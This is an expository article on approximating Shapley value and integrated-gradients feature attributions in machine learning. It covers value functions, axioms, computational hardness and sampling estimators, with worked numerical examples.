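# Approximating Shapley values and integrated gradients in practice

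## What the exact methods define and why they must be approximated

In machine learning, feature attribution means dividing a single prediction among the model's inputs. For example, if a bank's model computes a score from an applicant's income, age and existing debts, a feature attribution method gives each of these features a number, its attribution, that represents its share of the score. The division is nearly trivial for a linear model. If $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n$, feature $i$ adds $\beta_i x_i$ to the output, or $\beta_i(x_i-x'_i)$ when measured from a reference value $x'_i$ instead of zero. Even for a linear model, the attributions depend on the reference value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert et al., 2022) gives an example of a linear model with one feature for gender and a reference value of zero. The same person's gender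 gets an attribution of 0 under one coding of the feature and −10 under the opposite coding, although both versions of the model make identical predictions.

Neural networks and tree ensembles have no such coefficients, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Two definitions have become standard for them. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a feature over all the circumstances in which it could be added. Integrated gradients (IG) accumulates the model's sensitivity to a feature along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Both come from the game theory of sharing a joint cost, and people recommend both because they satisfy axioms, which are precise conditions on how a division of credit should behave. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this matters because a claim that a method satisfies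 an axiom is a theorem about the method, so it holds on every dataset. However, the theorem concerns the exact quantity, which software rarely computes.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players can form any group and each group earns a known sum. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

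In feature attribution the players are the features, $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that the method treats as present while it treats the others as absent. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

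The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$: how much the output moves when $i$ joins. The fraction in front has a simple origin. Line up all the features in random order. The chance that exactly the features in $S$ stand ahead of $i$ is the number of ways to arrange $S$ in front, times the number of ways to arrange the rest behind, divided by all $n!$ orderings. So the same quantity has a second formula,

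$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the orderings and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features ahead of $i$ in $\pi$. Switch the features on one at a time, note how far the output moves when $i$ comes on, and average over orderings.

### What stands in for an absent feature

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so the absent features must be filled in. The input $(x_S;z_{\bar S})$ takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$. Three value functions are in common use.

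The baseline value function replaces the absent features with their values in a single reference input $x'$, the baseline: $v(S)=f(x_S;x'_{\bar S})$. The marginal (or interventional) value function draws the absent features from the data distribution, regardless of the values of the present features, and averages the model's output: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}[f(x_S;Z_{\bar S})]$. The conditional (or observational) value function also averages the model's output, but draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.

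A model with two binary features shows the differences. Let $f=x_1x_2$, the logical AND of the features, and let the input be (1,1). In the data, (1,1) occurs with probability 0.4, (1,0) with 0.1, (0,1) with 0.2 and (0,0) with 0.3.

| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values $(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
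| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.35, 0.25) |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 1 | (0.367, 0.233) |

In the marginal row, $v(\{1\})$ fixes $x_1=1$ and lets $x_2$ vary as it does in the whole dataset, where it equals 1 with probability 0.6. In the conditional row, $x_2$ varies as it does among data points with $x_1=1$, where it equals 1 with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Each Shapley value is the average of a feature's contributions over the two possible orderings. With the marginal value function, $x_1$ contributes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if it comes first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. This is larger than the value for $x_2$ because $x_1$ equals 1 less often.

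Marginal Shapley values can also be computed by averaging baseline Shapley values over baselines from the data, as Chen and colleagues note, and several fast algorithms use this fact. In the AND model, the baseline (1,1) gives attributions (0, 0), since nothing changes; (1,0) gives (0, 1); (0,1) gives (1, 0); and (0,0) gives (0.5, 0.5). Weighting these by 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives the same marginal result, (0.35, 0.25).

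*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. The paper defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, then assumed that features are independent and replaced it with the marginal one to make the computation feasible. The two functions agree when features are independent, but otherwise they generally give different attributions, and researchers dispute which one an explanation should use.

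### Integrated gradients

IG needs no coalitions. It starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature moves slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead, because a model may have climbed on the way to that point and then gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced IG, illustrate this with $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ is the standard on-off unit of neural networks. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there, so at $x=2$ the gradient is zero although the feature produced the entire change. Their remedy is to average the gradient over the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and to multiply by the distance the feature has travelled:

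$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so IG gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

The same paper contains a small network, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, that is useful for comparing methods. Its output is 1 at the input (3,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0). Along the straight line from baseline to input, the features are $(3\alpha,\alpha)$, so the input to the outer ReLU is $2\alpha-1$, which becomes positive after $\alpha=0.5$. The gradient is 0 for both features before that point, and 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$ after it. IG is therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for $x_1$ and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for $x_2$. Baseline Shapley values also require the outputs at the two mixed inputs, $f(3,0)=2$ and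 $f(0,1)=0$. Feature $x_1$ contributes 2 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, while $x_2$ contributes 0 if first and −1 if second. Averaging over the two orders gives (1.5, −0.5), the same as IG.

The two methods agree in that example, but not in general. Take $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1,3) with baseline (0,0), a case Sundararajan and colleagues also discuss. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so the gradient for $x_2$ is 0 and IG gives (1, 0). Both attributions are exact, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective.

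The baseline Shapley value and IG differ in the paths they take from the baseline to the input, which sit at opposite corners of a box. Each ordering of the features gives a path along the edges of the box, and the baseline Shapley value averages over all $n!$ such paths, while IG follows the diagonal. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) connects the two by splitting every feature into $m$ small steps and treating each step as a separate player. As $m$ grows, the paths given by random orderings of these steps concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth model the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches its IG attribution.

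Unlike the Shapley value, IG also requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere along the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), where this condition fails. The whole line lies on the function's crease, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so IG is undefined. IG cannot be applied to tree ensembles for a similar reason, because their outputs change in jumps.

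### The axioms

The literature uses several names for the same few conditions. The table states each condition in two forms. The Shapley value satisfies the form for value functions, and IG satisfies the form for differentiable models.

| Axiom and other names | In words | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (efficiency, local accuracy, summation-to-delta) | Attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference output | $\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$ | $\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i=f(x)-f(x')$ |
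| Null-feature axiom (dummy, sensitivity(b)) | A feature that never changes the output receives zero | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i=0$ | If $\partial f/\partial x_i=0$ everywhere, then $\mathrm{IG}_i=0$ |
| Symmetry (anonymity, symmetry-preserving) | Features with interchangeable effects receive equal attributions | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$ | If swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $f$, and $x_i=x_j$, $x'_i=x'_j$, then $\mathrm{IG}_i=\mathrm{IG}_j$ |
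| Linearity | The attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions | $\phi_i(av+bw)=a\phi_i(v)+b\phi_i(w)$ | $\mathrm{IG}_i(af+bg)=a\,\mathrm{IG}_i(f)+b\,\mathrm{IG}_i(g)$ |
| Implementation invariance | Two models that compute the same function receive the same attributions | If $f(x)=g(x)$ for every $x$, then $\phi_i(f)=\phi_i(g)$ | If $f(x)=g(x)$ for every $x$, then $\mathrm{IG}_i(f)=\mathrm{IG}_i(g)$ |

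Completeness has a short proof for both methods. For Shapley values, the marginal contributions within any one ordering telescope to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$ because each step starts where the previous one ended. Every ordering gives the same total, so the average does too. For IG, the sum over features of $(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the slope of the output along the line from $x'$ to $x$, and integrating that slope gives $f(x)-f(x')$.

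Implementation invariance means that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. For example, the ReLU model can also be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. For $x_1\ge1$ the inner terms are equal, and for $x_1<1$ both networks output 0. Exact Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs and IG only on the gradients of the overall function, so both give (1.5, −0.5) for either network. A method that passes credit back layer by layer is not guaranteed to give both networks the same attributions.

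Completeness, the null-feature axiom, symmetry and linearity together allow only one way to divide a given $v$. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this with unanimity games, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of some fixed group and 0 otherwise. In each such game, the axioms give players outside the group zero and members equal shares that sum to 1. Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines its attributions too. The AND model with baseline (0,0) is itself a unanimity game, so the axioms yield (0.5, 0.5) without any formula.

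Lundberg and Lee argued for the Shapley value from a different list of conditions: local accuracy, missingness (a feature absent from the input gets no credit) and consistency (if a feature's marginal contributions do not fall, neither does its attribution). Symmetry is also needed, although they considered it redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this with a rule that fixes one ordering of the features and credits each with its marginal contribution in that ordering. The rule meets all three conditions but does not give the Shapley value. For the AND model with baseline (0,0) and $x_1$ first, it assigns (0, 1). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) therefore restores a symmetry condition to the list.

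The uniqueness claim for IG also needed correction. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, the null-feature axiom, linearity and completeness. They took this from a theorem about cost functions that never decrease. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, observed that a network's output can decrease, and that the claim, read as the theorem requires, is then false. The claim holds if we add an axiom that no attribution may be negative when the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input. IG still satisfies the axioms in the table.

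The Shapley axioms are statements about $v$, which depends on the data as well as on the model. The AND function treats its two features identically, and both equal 1 at the input, yet their marginal attributions are 0.35 and 0.25. This does not violate symmetry, because $v(\{1\})=0.6$ and $v(\{2\})=0.5$, so the features are not interchangeable in $v$. With the conditional value function, even a feature that the model ignores can receive credit if it correlates with one that the model uses.

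### Why exact values are out of reach

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ coalitions, so twenty features give 1,048,576. The marginal value function requires a model evaluation for each coalition with each row of data used to fill in the features outside it. With 100 rows, explaining one prediction takes about 105 million evaluations for twenty features and over 100 billion for thirty.

Measured running times confirm the arithmetic. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) timed the enumerating algorithm of the widely used shap library on small neural networks, using 100 rows of data to fill in missing features. It finished in seconds at up to about $2^{20}$ coalitions and ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card beyond that. Their own method computes guaranteed bounds on the model's output over whole blocks of coalitions at once and splits a block only where its bounds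 are too loose. On tabular data it reached exact values at $2^{25}$ coalitions, with a median time of 316 seconds. For one network and one image of a handwritten digit, cut into 64 patches, it handled $2^{64}$ coalitions in 34 seconds, because the output was constant across very many of them. On three tabular datasets with fewer than 60 features, however, the method produced no tight bounds.

An efficient exact method that works for all models is unlikely to exist. For neural networks the exact computation is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems that computer scientists regard as harder than NP-hard ones. Choosing a simpler value function does not help, since *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves hardness for a range of networks even with a single baseline. Exact values can be computed efficiently for some model families, including linear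 models and, with suitable value functions, decision trees.

IG avoids the exponential number of coalitions, but its integral can be hard to compute exactly. The integral has a closed form when the gradient along the line is simple. For $x_1x_2$ from (0,0) to (1,1), it is $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=0.5$ for each feature. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant between switching points, so in principle one could locate every switch and add up the pieces, as with the single switch at $\alpha=0.5$ above. But a large network can have a great many switches, and networks with other activation functions generally have no closed form. Software therefore evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points, often 20 to 300, and sums the results. For a 100 × 100 pixel image, this still takes much less computation than the Shapley value, where a single ordering alone requires about 10,000 model evaluations.

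### Three sources of error

Suppose a program returns (0.30, 0.30) for the AND model. This result can differ from what the user wanted for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

One source of error is the choice of value function. If a user wants conditional Shapley values but runs an estimator built on the marginal value function, more computing time will bring the estimate for $x_1$ closer to 0.35, even though the correct value is 0.367. Chen and colleagues classify 24 algorithms by value function and estimation method separately. This distinction is useful because more computation reduces only the estimation error.

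The finite background sample also introduces error. The marginal value function is an expectation over the data distribution, which software replaces with an average over a set of rows, commonly 100. Suppose a sample of ten rows contains (1,1) five times, (1,0) once, (0,1) once and (0,0) three times. The exact Shapley values for that sample are (0.25, 0.25), so the difference between the two features disappears. With 100 random rows, sampling alone gives the attribution of $x_1$ a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the two features swap rank in roughly one sample in forty. A fixed baseline does not require this sampling. The conditional value function is harder to estimate. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so it must be approximated, which introduces its own errors.

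*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how much the background matters on real data. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP estimators on the same model and input with five different background samples of 100 rows. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, two runs had no top-three features in common. Both the background sample and the coalition sample could contribute to that difference, because the dataset has 16 features and the estimator evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions. The other three datasets have ten features or fewer, so the same limit covers every coalition, and the variation between Kernel SHAP runs should come from the background rows. On the two larger of these datasets, this variation was generally greater than the variation from retraining the model. Hwang and colleagues also tested backgrounds compressed by clustering.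 These gave less variation between runs, but they define a different value function, and the attributions could be far from those for the full training data.

The remaining error is numerical and comes from visiting only some coalitions or orderings, or from replacing IG's integral with a sum. In the AND model with the marginal value function, the ordering that starts with $x_1$ gives (0.2, 0.4) and the other gives (0.5, 0.1). The exact Shapley values are the average of the two, (0.35, 0.25), so an estimator that draws only one ordering is far off even with perfect knowledge of the data distribution.

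Completeness suggests a check on this last error. The completeness gap is the sum of the computed attributions $\hat\phi_i$ minus the output change they should add up to:

$$\delta=\sum_i\hat\phi_i-\bigl[v(N)-v(\varnothing)\bigr],$$

with $f(x)-f(x')$ in the bracket for IG. The attribution library Captum reports it under the name "convergence delta". If a program returned (1.6, −0.5) for the ReLU model, the gap would be 0.1, a sure sign of numerical error. A gap of zero is weaker evidence. Both single orderings of the AND model sum to exactly 0.6, the correct total. The ten-row background sample passes too, since its attributions sum to 0.5 and the sample's own average output is 0.5.

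## Sampling feature orderings

The Shapley value is an average over all $n!$ orderings of the features, so the simplest way to approximate it is to average over a random sample of orderings. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, credit this method, permutation sampling, to Castro and colleagues in game theory and to Štrumbelj and Kononenko in machine learning. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random ordering of the features.
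2. Compute $v(\varnothing)$, the output with every feature absent.
3. Switch the features on one at a time in that order. After each one, compute the output again and record the change as that feature's contribution.
4. Repeat for $m$ orderings and average each feature's $m$ contributions.

If $\Delta_i^{(t)}$ is the contribution of feature $i$ in the $t$-th ordering, the estimate is $\hat\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m\Delta_i^{(t)}$. All $n!$ orderings are equally likely, so the expected value of $\Delta_i^{(t)}$ is its average over all of them, which is $\phi_i$. The mean of $m$ contributions has the same expected value, so the estimator is unbiased. Its variance is $\sigma_i^2/m$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's contribution across orderings. The typical error is therefore $\sigma_i/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many orderings, and getting one more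 correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. In a linear model with a fixed baseline, a feature contributes the same amount in every ordering, so $\sigma_i=0$ and one ordering is enough.

Each ordering requires $n-1$ new values of $v$, because $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$ are the same every time. For twenty features and 100 orderings, this makes 1,902 values, compared with 1,048,576 for the exact computation. If each value is an average over 100 background rows, the program runs the model about 190,000 times instead of 105 million. A faster variant draws one random background row per ordering and fills in all absent features from it, which reduces the total to about 2,000 model evaluations. The estimate is still unbiased, since marginal Shapley values are averages of baseline Shapley values, but the contributions vary more because they now depend on the row as well as the ordering.

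*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives the number of orderings needed for a given accuracy when the variance or the range of the contributions is known. This number depends heavily on the inequality used. For a feature that contributes 0 or 1 with equal probability, the normal approximation gives 9,604 orderings for an error below 0.01 with 95% probability. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, gives 18,445, and Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 50,000.

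### Which axioms survive

We add a third feature, which the model ignores, to the AND example, so that $f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1x_2$. With input (1,1,1) and baseline (0,0,0), the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0). In any ordering, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the later of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is set to 1. The table lists all six orderings, each next to its reverse.

| Ordering | Contributions of $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | Reverse ordering | Contributions of $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ |
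|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1, 3, 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2, 3, 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3, 1, 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2, 1, 3 | (1, 0, 0) |

The null-feature axiom holds exactly, however few orderings the program draws, because the unused feature contributes 0 in every ordering. This requires a deterministic value function that ignores the unused feature. Some programs instead draw new background rows for every call. With the data distribution from the previous section and 100 new rows per call, switching on $x_3$ first would by chance change the estimated output by about 0.07 in a typical ordering.

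Completeness also holds exactly if all features share the same orderings, even when the individual attributions are inaccurate, because the contributions in each ordering telescope to the correct total of 1.

The older method of Shapley sampling values draws separate orderings for each feature, so it loses this property. With 100 orderings for $x_1$ and another 100 for $x_2$, the sum of the attributions has a standard deviation of 0.07 and equals 1 exactly only about 6% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that sharing orderings also halves the number of evaluations, because the output after adding one feature is the starting point for the next. With separate orderings, however, a program can use more orderings for features whose contributions vary widely and fewer for features whose estimates have already converged.

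Software can restore the correct total by dividing the gap equally among the features. Chen and colleagues note that this correction never increases the Euclidean distance between the attributions and the true values, and adds no bias. However, it violates the null-feature axiom. If separate sampling returns (0.56, 0.50, 0), the correction subtracts 0.02 from each attribution and gives (0.54, 0.48, −0.02), so the unused feature has a negative attribution.

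Symmetry fails even with shared orderings. The two used features have identical effects, but their attributions after $m$ orderings are the fractions of orderings in which each came later. These are equal only if the orderings split exactly in half, which has a probability of about 8% with 100 orderings. More orderings make an exact tie less likely but tend to make the difference between the attributions smaller. With 10,000 orderings, the probability of a tie is about 0.8%, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.01, down from 0.1 with 100.

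Sampled Shapley estimates satisfy linearity and implementation invariance exactly if the program uses the same orderings for every model, for example by fixing the random seed. The estimate for a weighted sum of models is then the weighted sum of their estimates, and two networks that compute the same function have identical attributions. If the program draws new orderings for each model, both properties hold only on average.

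### Adding the reverse of each ordering

In the table, every ordering and its reverse average to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so one such pair gives the exact answer. The same is true whenever $v$ is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features. A term with one feature contributes the same amount in every ordering. A term with two features goes entirely to whichever comes later, so averaging an ordering with its reverse gives each feature half, which is its Shapley share. Mayer and Wüthrich proved this property, which had appeared without proof in the shap library's manual.

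Interactions of three or more features break the guarantee. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with a zero baseline, the last feature in an ordering gets 1, so averaging an ordering with its reverse gives half to the first feature, half to the last and nothing to the middle one. The correct share is a third each. Pairing still helps, since the variance is half that of two independent orderings. But pairing is useless if the output is 1 when an odd number of three binary features are on and 0 otherwise. In any ordering, the first feature contributes 1, the second −1 and the third 1, so the reverse ordering repeats each feature's contribution and adds no information. The conditional value function can also introduce higher-order interactions that the model lacks, because the expected value of one feature can depend on all the others jointly.

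Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that when features fall into groups that don't interact with each other, the method's errors can move credit within a group but not between groups. They tested a value function with five features, in which the first two interact only with each other and the last three interact in a more complicated way. A single pair of orderings gave the first two their exact values, −0.8153 and −0.1830. The other three received −1.5522, 1.4810 and 0.3431, far from the correct −1.1116, 0.5998 and 0.7837, but the estimates and the correct values both sum to 0.2719.

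### Probably approximate Shapley fairness

If symmetry fails in almost every run, we can instead seek a guarantee that it fails by only a small amount. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) develops such a guarantee. Its main setting is data valuation, where the players are training examples and $v(S)$ is the test accuracy of a model trained on $S$. In that setting, symmetry means that two identical examples should have the same price. The theory applies equally to features.

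Each player gets a tolerance $t_i=\varepsilon_1|\phi_i|+\varepsilon_2$, which combines a relative error $\varepsilon_1$ with an absolute error $\varepsilon_2$. Zhou and colleagues then relax three axioms:

- **Nullity:** if $\phi_i=0$, then $|\hat\phi_i|\le\varepsilon_2$.
- **Symmetry:** if $\phi_i=\phi_j$, then $|\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j|\le t_i+t_j$.
- **Desirability:** if $i$ never contributes less than $j$ to a coalition and sometimes contributes more, then $\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j>-(t_i+t_j)$.

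Estimates are $(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\delta)$-Shapley fair if all three conditions hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. Exact Shapley values satisfy this definition with $\varepsilon_1=\varepsilon_2=\delta=0$. Zhou and colleagues leave out completeness because they consider it a poor fit for machine learning, and linearity because they study only one value function at a time.

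The guarantee depends on a signal-to-noise ratio that they call the fidelity score:

$$F_i=\frac{(|\phi_i|+\varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)}.$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that $\hat\phi_i$ differs from $\phi_i$ by more than $t_i$ is at most $\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)/t_i^2$, which equals $1/(\varepsilon_1^2F_i)$. The three conditions hold if every estimate is within its tolerance. Summing the failure probabilities over the $n$ players gives $\delta=n/(\varepsilon_1^2F_{\min})$, where $F_{\min}$ is the lowest fidelity score. If the estimates are independent, $\delta$ can be lowered slightly to $1-(1-1/(\varepsilon_1^2F_{\min}))^n$.

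The bound is very loose. In the three-feature AND model with 100 shared orderings, $\varepsilon_1=0.2$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.02$, the two used features have a fidelity score of $0.6^2/0.0025=144$. The bound then gives $\delta=0.52$, which guarantees fairness with a probability of only 48%, although the actual probability is about 99%. Raising the guarantee to 95% would take about 1,040 orderings.

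Since the guarantee depends on the lowest fidelity score, Zhou and colleagues designed the greedy active estimator to raise it. After a pilot round, the algorithm gives each new sample to the player with the lowest estimated score. It also draws coalition sizes more often if the player's contributions at those sizes are large, and reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. For $x_1$ in the AND model, the ideal probabilities for coalitions of 0, 1 and 2 other features are 0, 0.41 and 0.59, which would reduce the variance of a single draw from 0.25 to 0.074. In practice the algorithm must estimate these probabilities from the pilot data, so a parameter $\alpha$ pulls them towards uniform. Because each player has its own samples, the attributions no longer add up exactly to the correct total.

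To test symmetry, Zhou and colleagues took 50 training examples, copied each one, and estimated the values of all 100. Each method received 20 pilot orderings and then 2,000 further contributions, an average of 20 per example. On both synthetic and forest cover data, the existing methods' lowest fidelity score stayed close to zero, while the greedy active estimator's rose as it drew more samples. The greedy active estimator also left a smaller proportion of duplicate pairs outside the tolerance.

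The table gives the mean absolute percentage error in three other experiments, with $\alpha=5$ for the greedy active estimator and standard errors in brackets.

| What the players are | Permutation sampling | Greedy active estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 datasets of credit card transactions | 3.9% (0.8) | 2.1% (0.3) |
| 10 contributors of hotel reviews | 3.5% (0.6) | 1.2% (0.1) |
| 7 features of a wine classifier | 4.4% (0.8) | 3.1% (0.6) |

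The improvement is clear for the hotel reviews but within the noise for feature attribution. The wine experiment is also unrepresentative, since seven features have only 128 coalitions and each method received 1,300 contributions. Enumerating every coalition would have taken less computation and given exact values. Counting contributions instead of values of $v$ also leaves out the saving from shared orderings. The error also depends on $\alpha$, and it rose to 10% on the credit card datasets with $\alpha=0$, which relies entirely on the pilot data.

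### Stratified sampling

A feature's Shapley value is the average of its mean contributions to coalitions of each size from 0 to $n-1$. Stratified sampling also reduces the variance, by fixing the number of samples at each size, which random orderings leave to chance. In the AND model, $x_1$ contributes 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to half of the coalitions with one other feature, and 1 to the coalition with both, so its contribution varies only at size 1. Sampling the three sizes equally often reduces the variance from $0.25/m$ to $0.083/m$.

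Stratifying for each feature separately again gives up the exact total. Sampling an ordering together with all its rotations avoids this, for example 1,2,3, then 2,3,1, then 3,1,2. Every feature occupies every position once, and each rotation is still a complete ordering with the correct sum. In the AND model this gives the same variance of $0.083/m$. Reversals and rotations both reduce variance by making the sampled orderings depend on each other. *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (2019) also uses dependent orderings for this purpose.

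### Using every value for every feature

Permutation sampling uses each value of $v$ in the estimates for at most two features, the one just turned on and the one turned on next. With 100 features, that value does not contribute to the other 98 estimates. Wang and Jia (2023) explain in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* that this adds a factor of $n$ to the theoretical number of evaluations.

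Maximum sample reuse would use every value for all features. One way to do this is to sample coalitions from a single distribution and subtract the average output of those without feature $i$ from the average output of those with it. Wang and Jia report that no distribution makes this difference equal the Shapley value for every feature. The Shapley formula gives $v(S)$ different weights for members and non-members of $S$, in the ratio $(n-|S|)/|S|$. This ratio changes with the size of the coalition, but sampling from a single distribution would make it the same for all coalitions.

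Averaging separately at each size solves the problem. The One-for-All estimator, which *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes, uses the identity

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbb E\bigl[v(S)\mid |S|=s,\ i\in S\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[v(S)\mid |S|=s-1,\ i\notin S\bigr]\Bigr).$$

It first computes $v$ for all coalitions of size 0, 1, $n-1$ and $n$, which takes $2n+2$ evaluations. It then samples coalitions of the remaining sizes, choosing size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$. It adds each sampled value to one average per feature, of the first kind if the feature is in the coalition and of the second kind if it is not.

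The disadvantage is that the estimator no longer compares the same coalition with and without a feature. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) gives the variance of a related estimator as $\sigma_+^2/m_++\sigma_-^2/m_-$, where $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ measure how much the outputs vary with and without the feature, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the numbers of samples. Suppose one feature always adds 10 to the output and 19 others do nothing. One ordering gives all twenty attributions exactly. With 100 coalitions that include an unused feature and 100 that don't, the related estimator gives that feature an attribution with a standard deviation of about 0.7, because the important feature appears by chance more often in one set than in the other. Grouping coalitions by size reduces this noise but does not remove it, so such estimators can violate both completeness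 and the null-feature axiom.

Reuse therefore helps when a feature's contributions vary about as much as the outputs do, and is inefficient when contributions are stable. This explains why several studies found no noticeable practical advantage in an earlier method based on group testing, although in theory it needs far fewer evaluations than permutation sampling, roughly proportional to $n$ instead of $n^2$. Wang and Jia, who describe this result, attribute it to the low variance of directly sampled contributions when $n$ is small.

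Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show how to reduce the disadvantage. They approximate $v$ with a simpler function $h$ whose Shapley values are easy to compute, and sample only to estimate the Shapley values of the remainder $v-h$. In the example above, an additive $h$ would capture the whole output and leave nothing to estimate. Their analysis also covers One-for-All and regression estimators such as KernelSHAP, because they implicitly use this kind of approximation. Their method, EASE, uses pilot samples to choose $h$ and the sampling probabilities, and had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations.

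### Standard errors and unsettled rankings

Permutation sampling gives an error estimate without extra model evaluations. If $s_i$ is the sample standard deviation of the $m$ recorded contributions, the standard error is $s_i/\sqrt m$, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is $\hat\phi_i\pm1.96\,s_i/\sqrt m$. *SHAP@k* (2023) credits this interval formula to Merrick and colleagues. If $x_1$ comes later than $x_2$ in 54 of 100 orderings of the AND model, its estimated attribution is 0.54 with a standard error of 0.05, and the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.64.

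When each ordering is paired with its reverse, the average of each pair counts as one observation in the standard error. Treating the two orderings as independent would give a standard error of about 0.05 for the AND model, although the estimate is exact. The standard error can also be too small when a feature rarely changes the output. If the output is 1 only when ten features are all present, each feature contributes only when it comes last, which happens in one ordering in ten. After 20 orderings, there is a 12% chance that a given feature has never contributed. The program would then report an attribution of 0 with a standard error of 0, although the correct attribution is 0.1.

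These standard errors also leave out any error from using a fixed background sample. They include it if a new row is drawn from the data for each ordering, because the recorded contributions then vary with the row.

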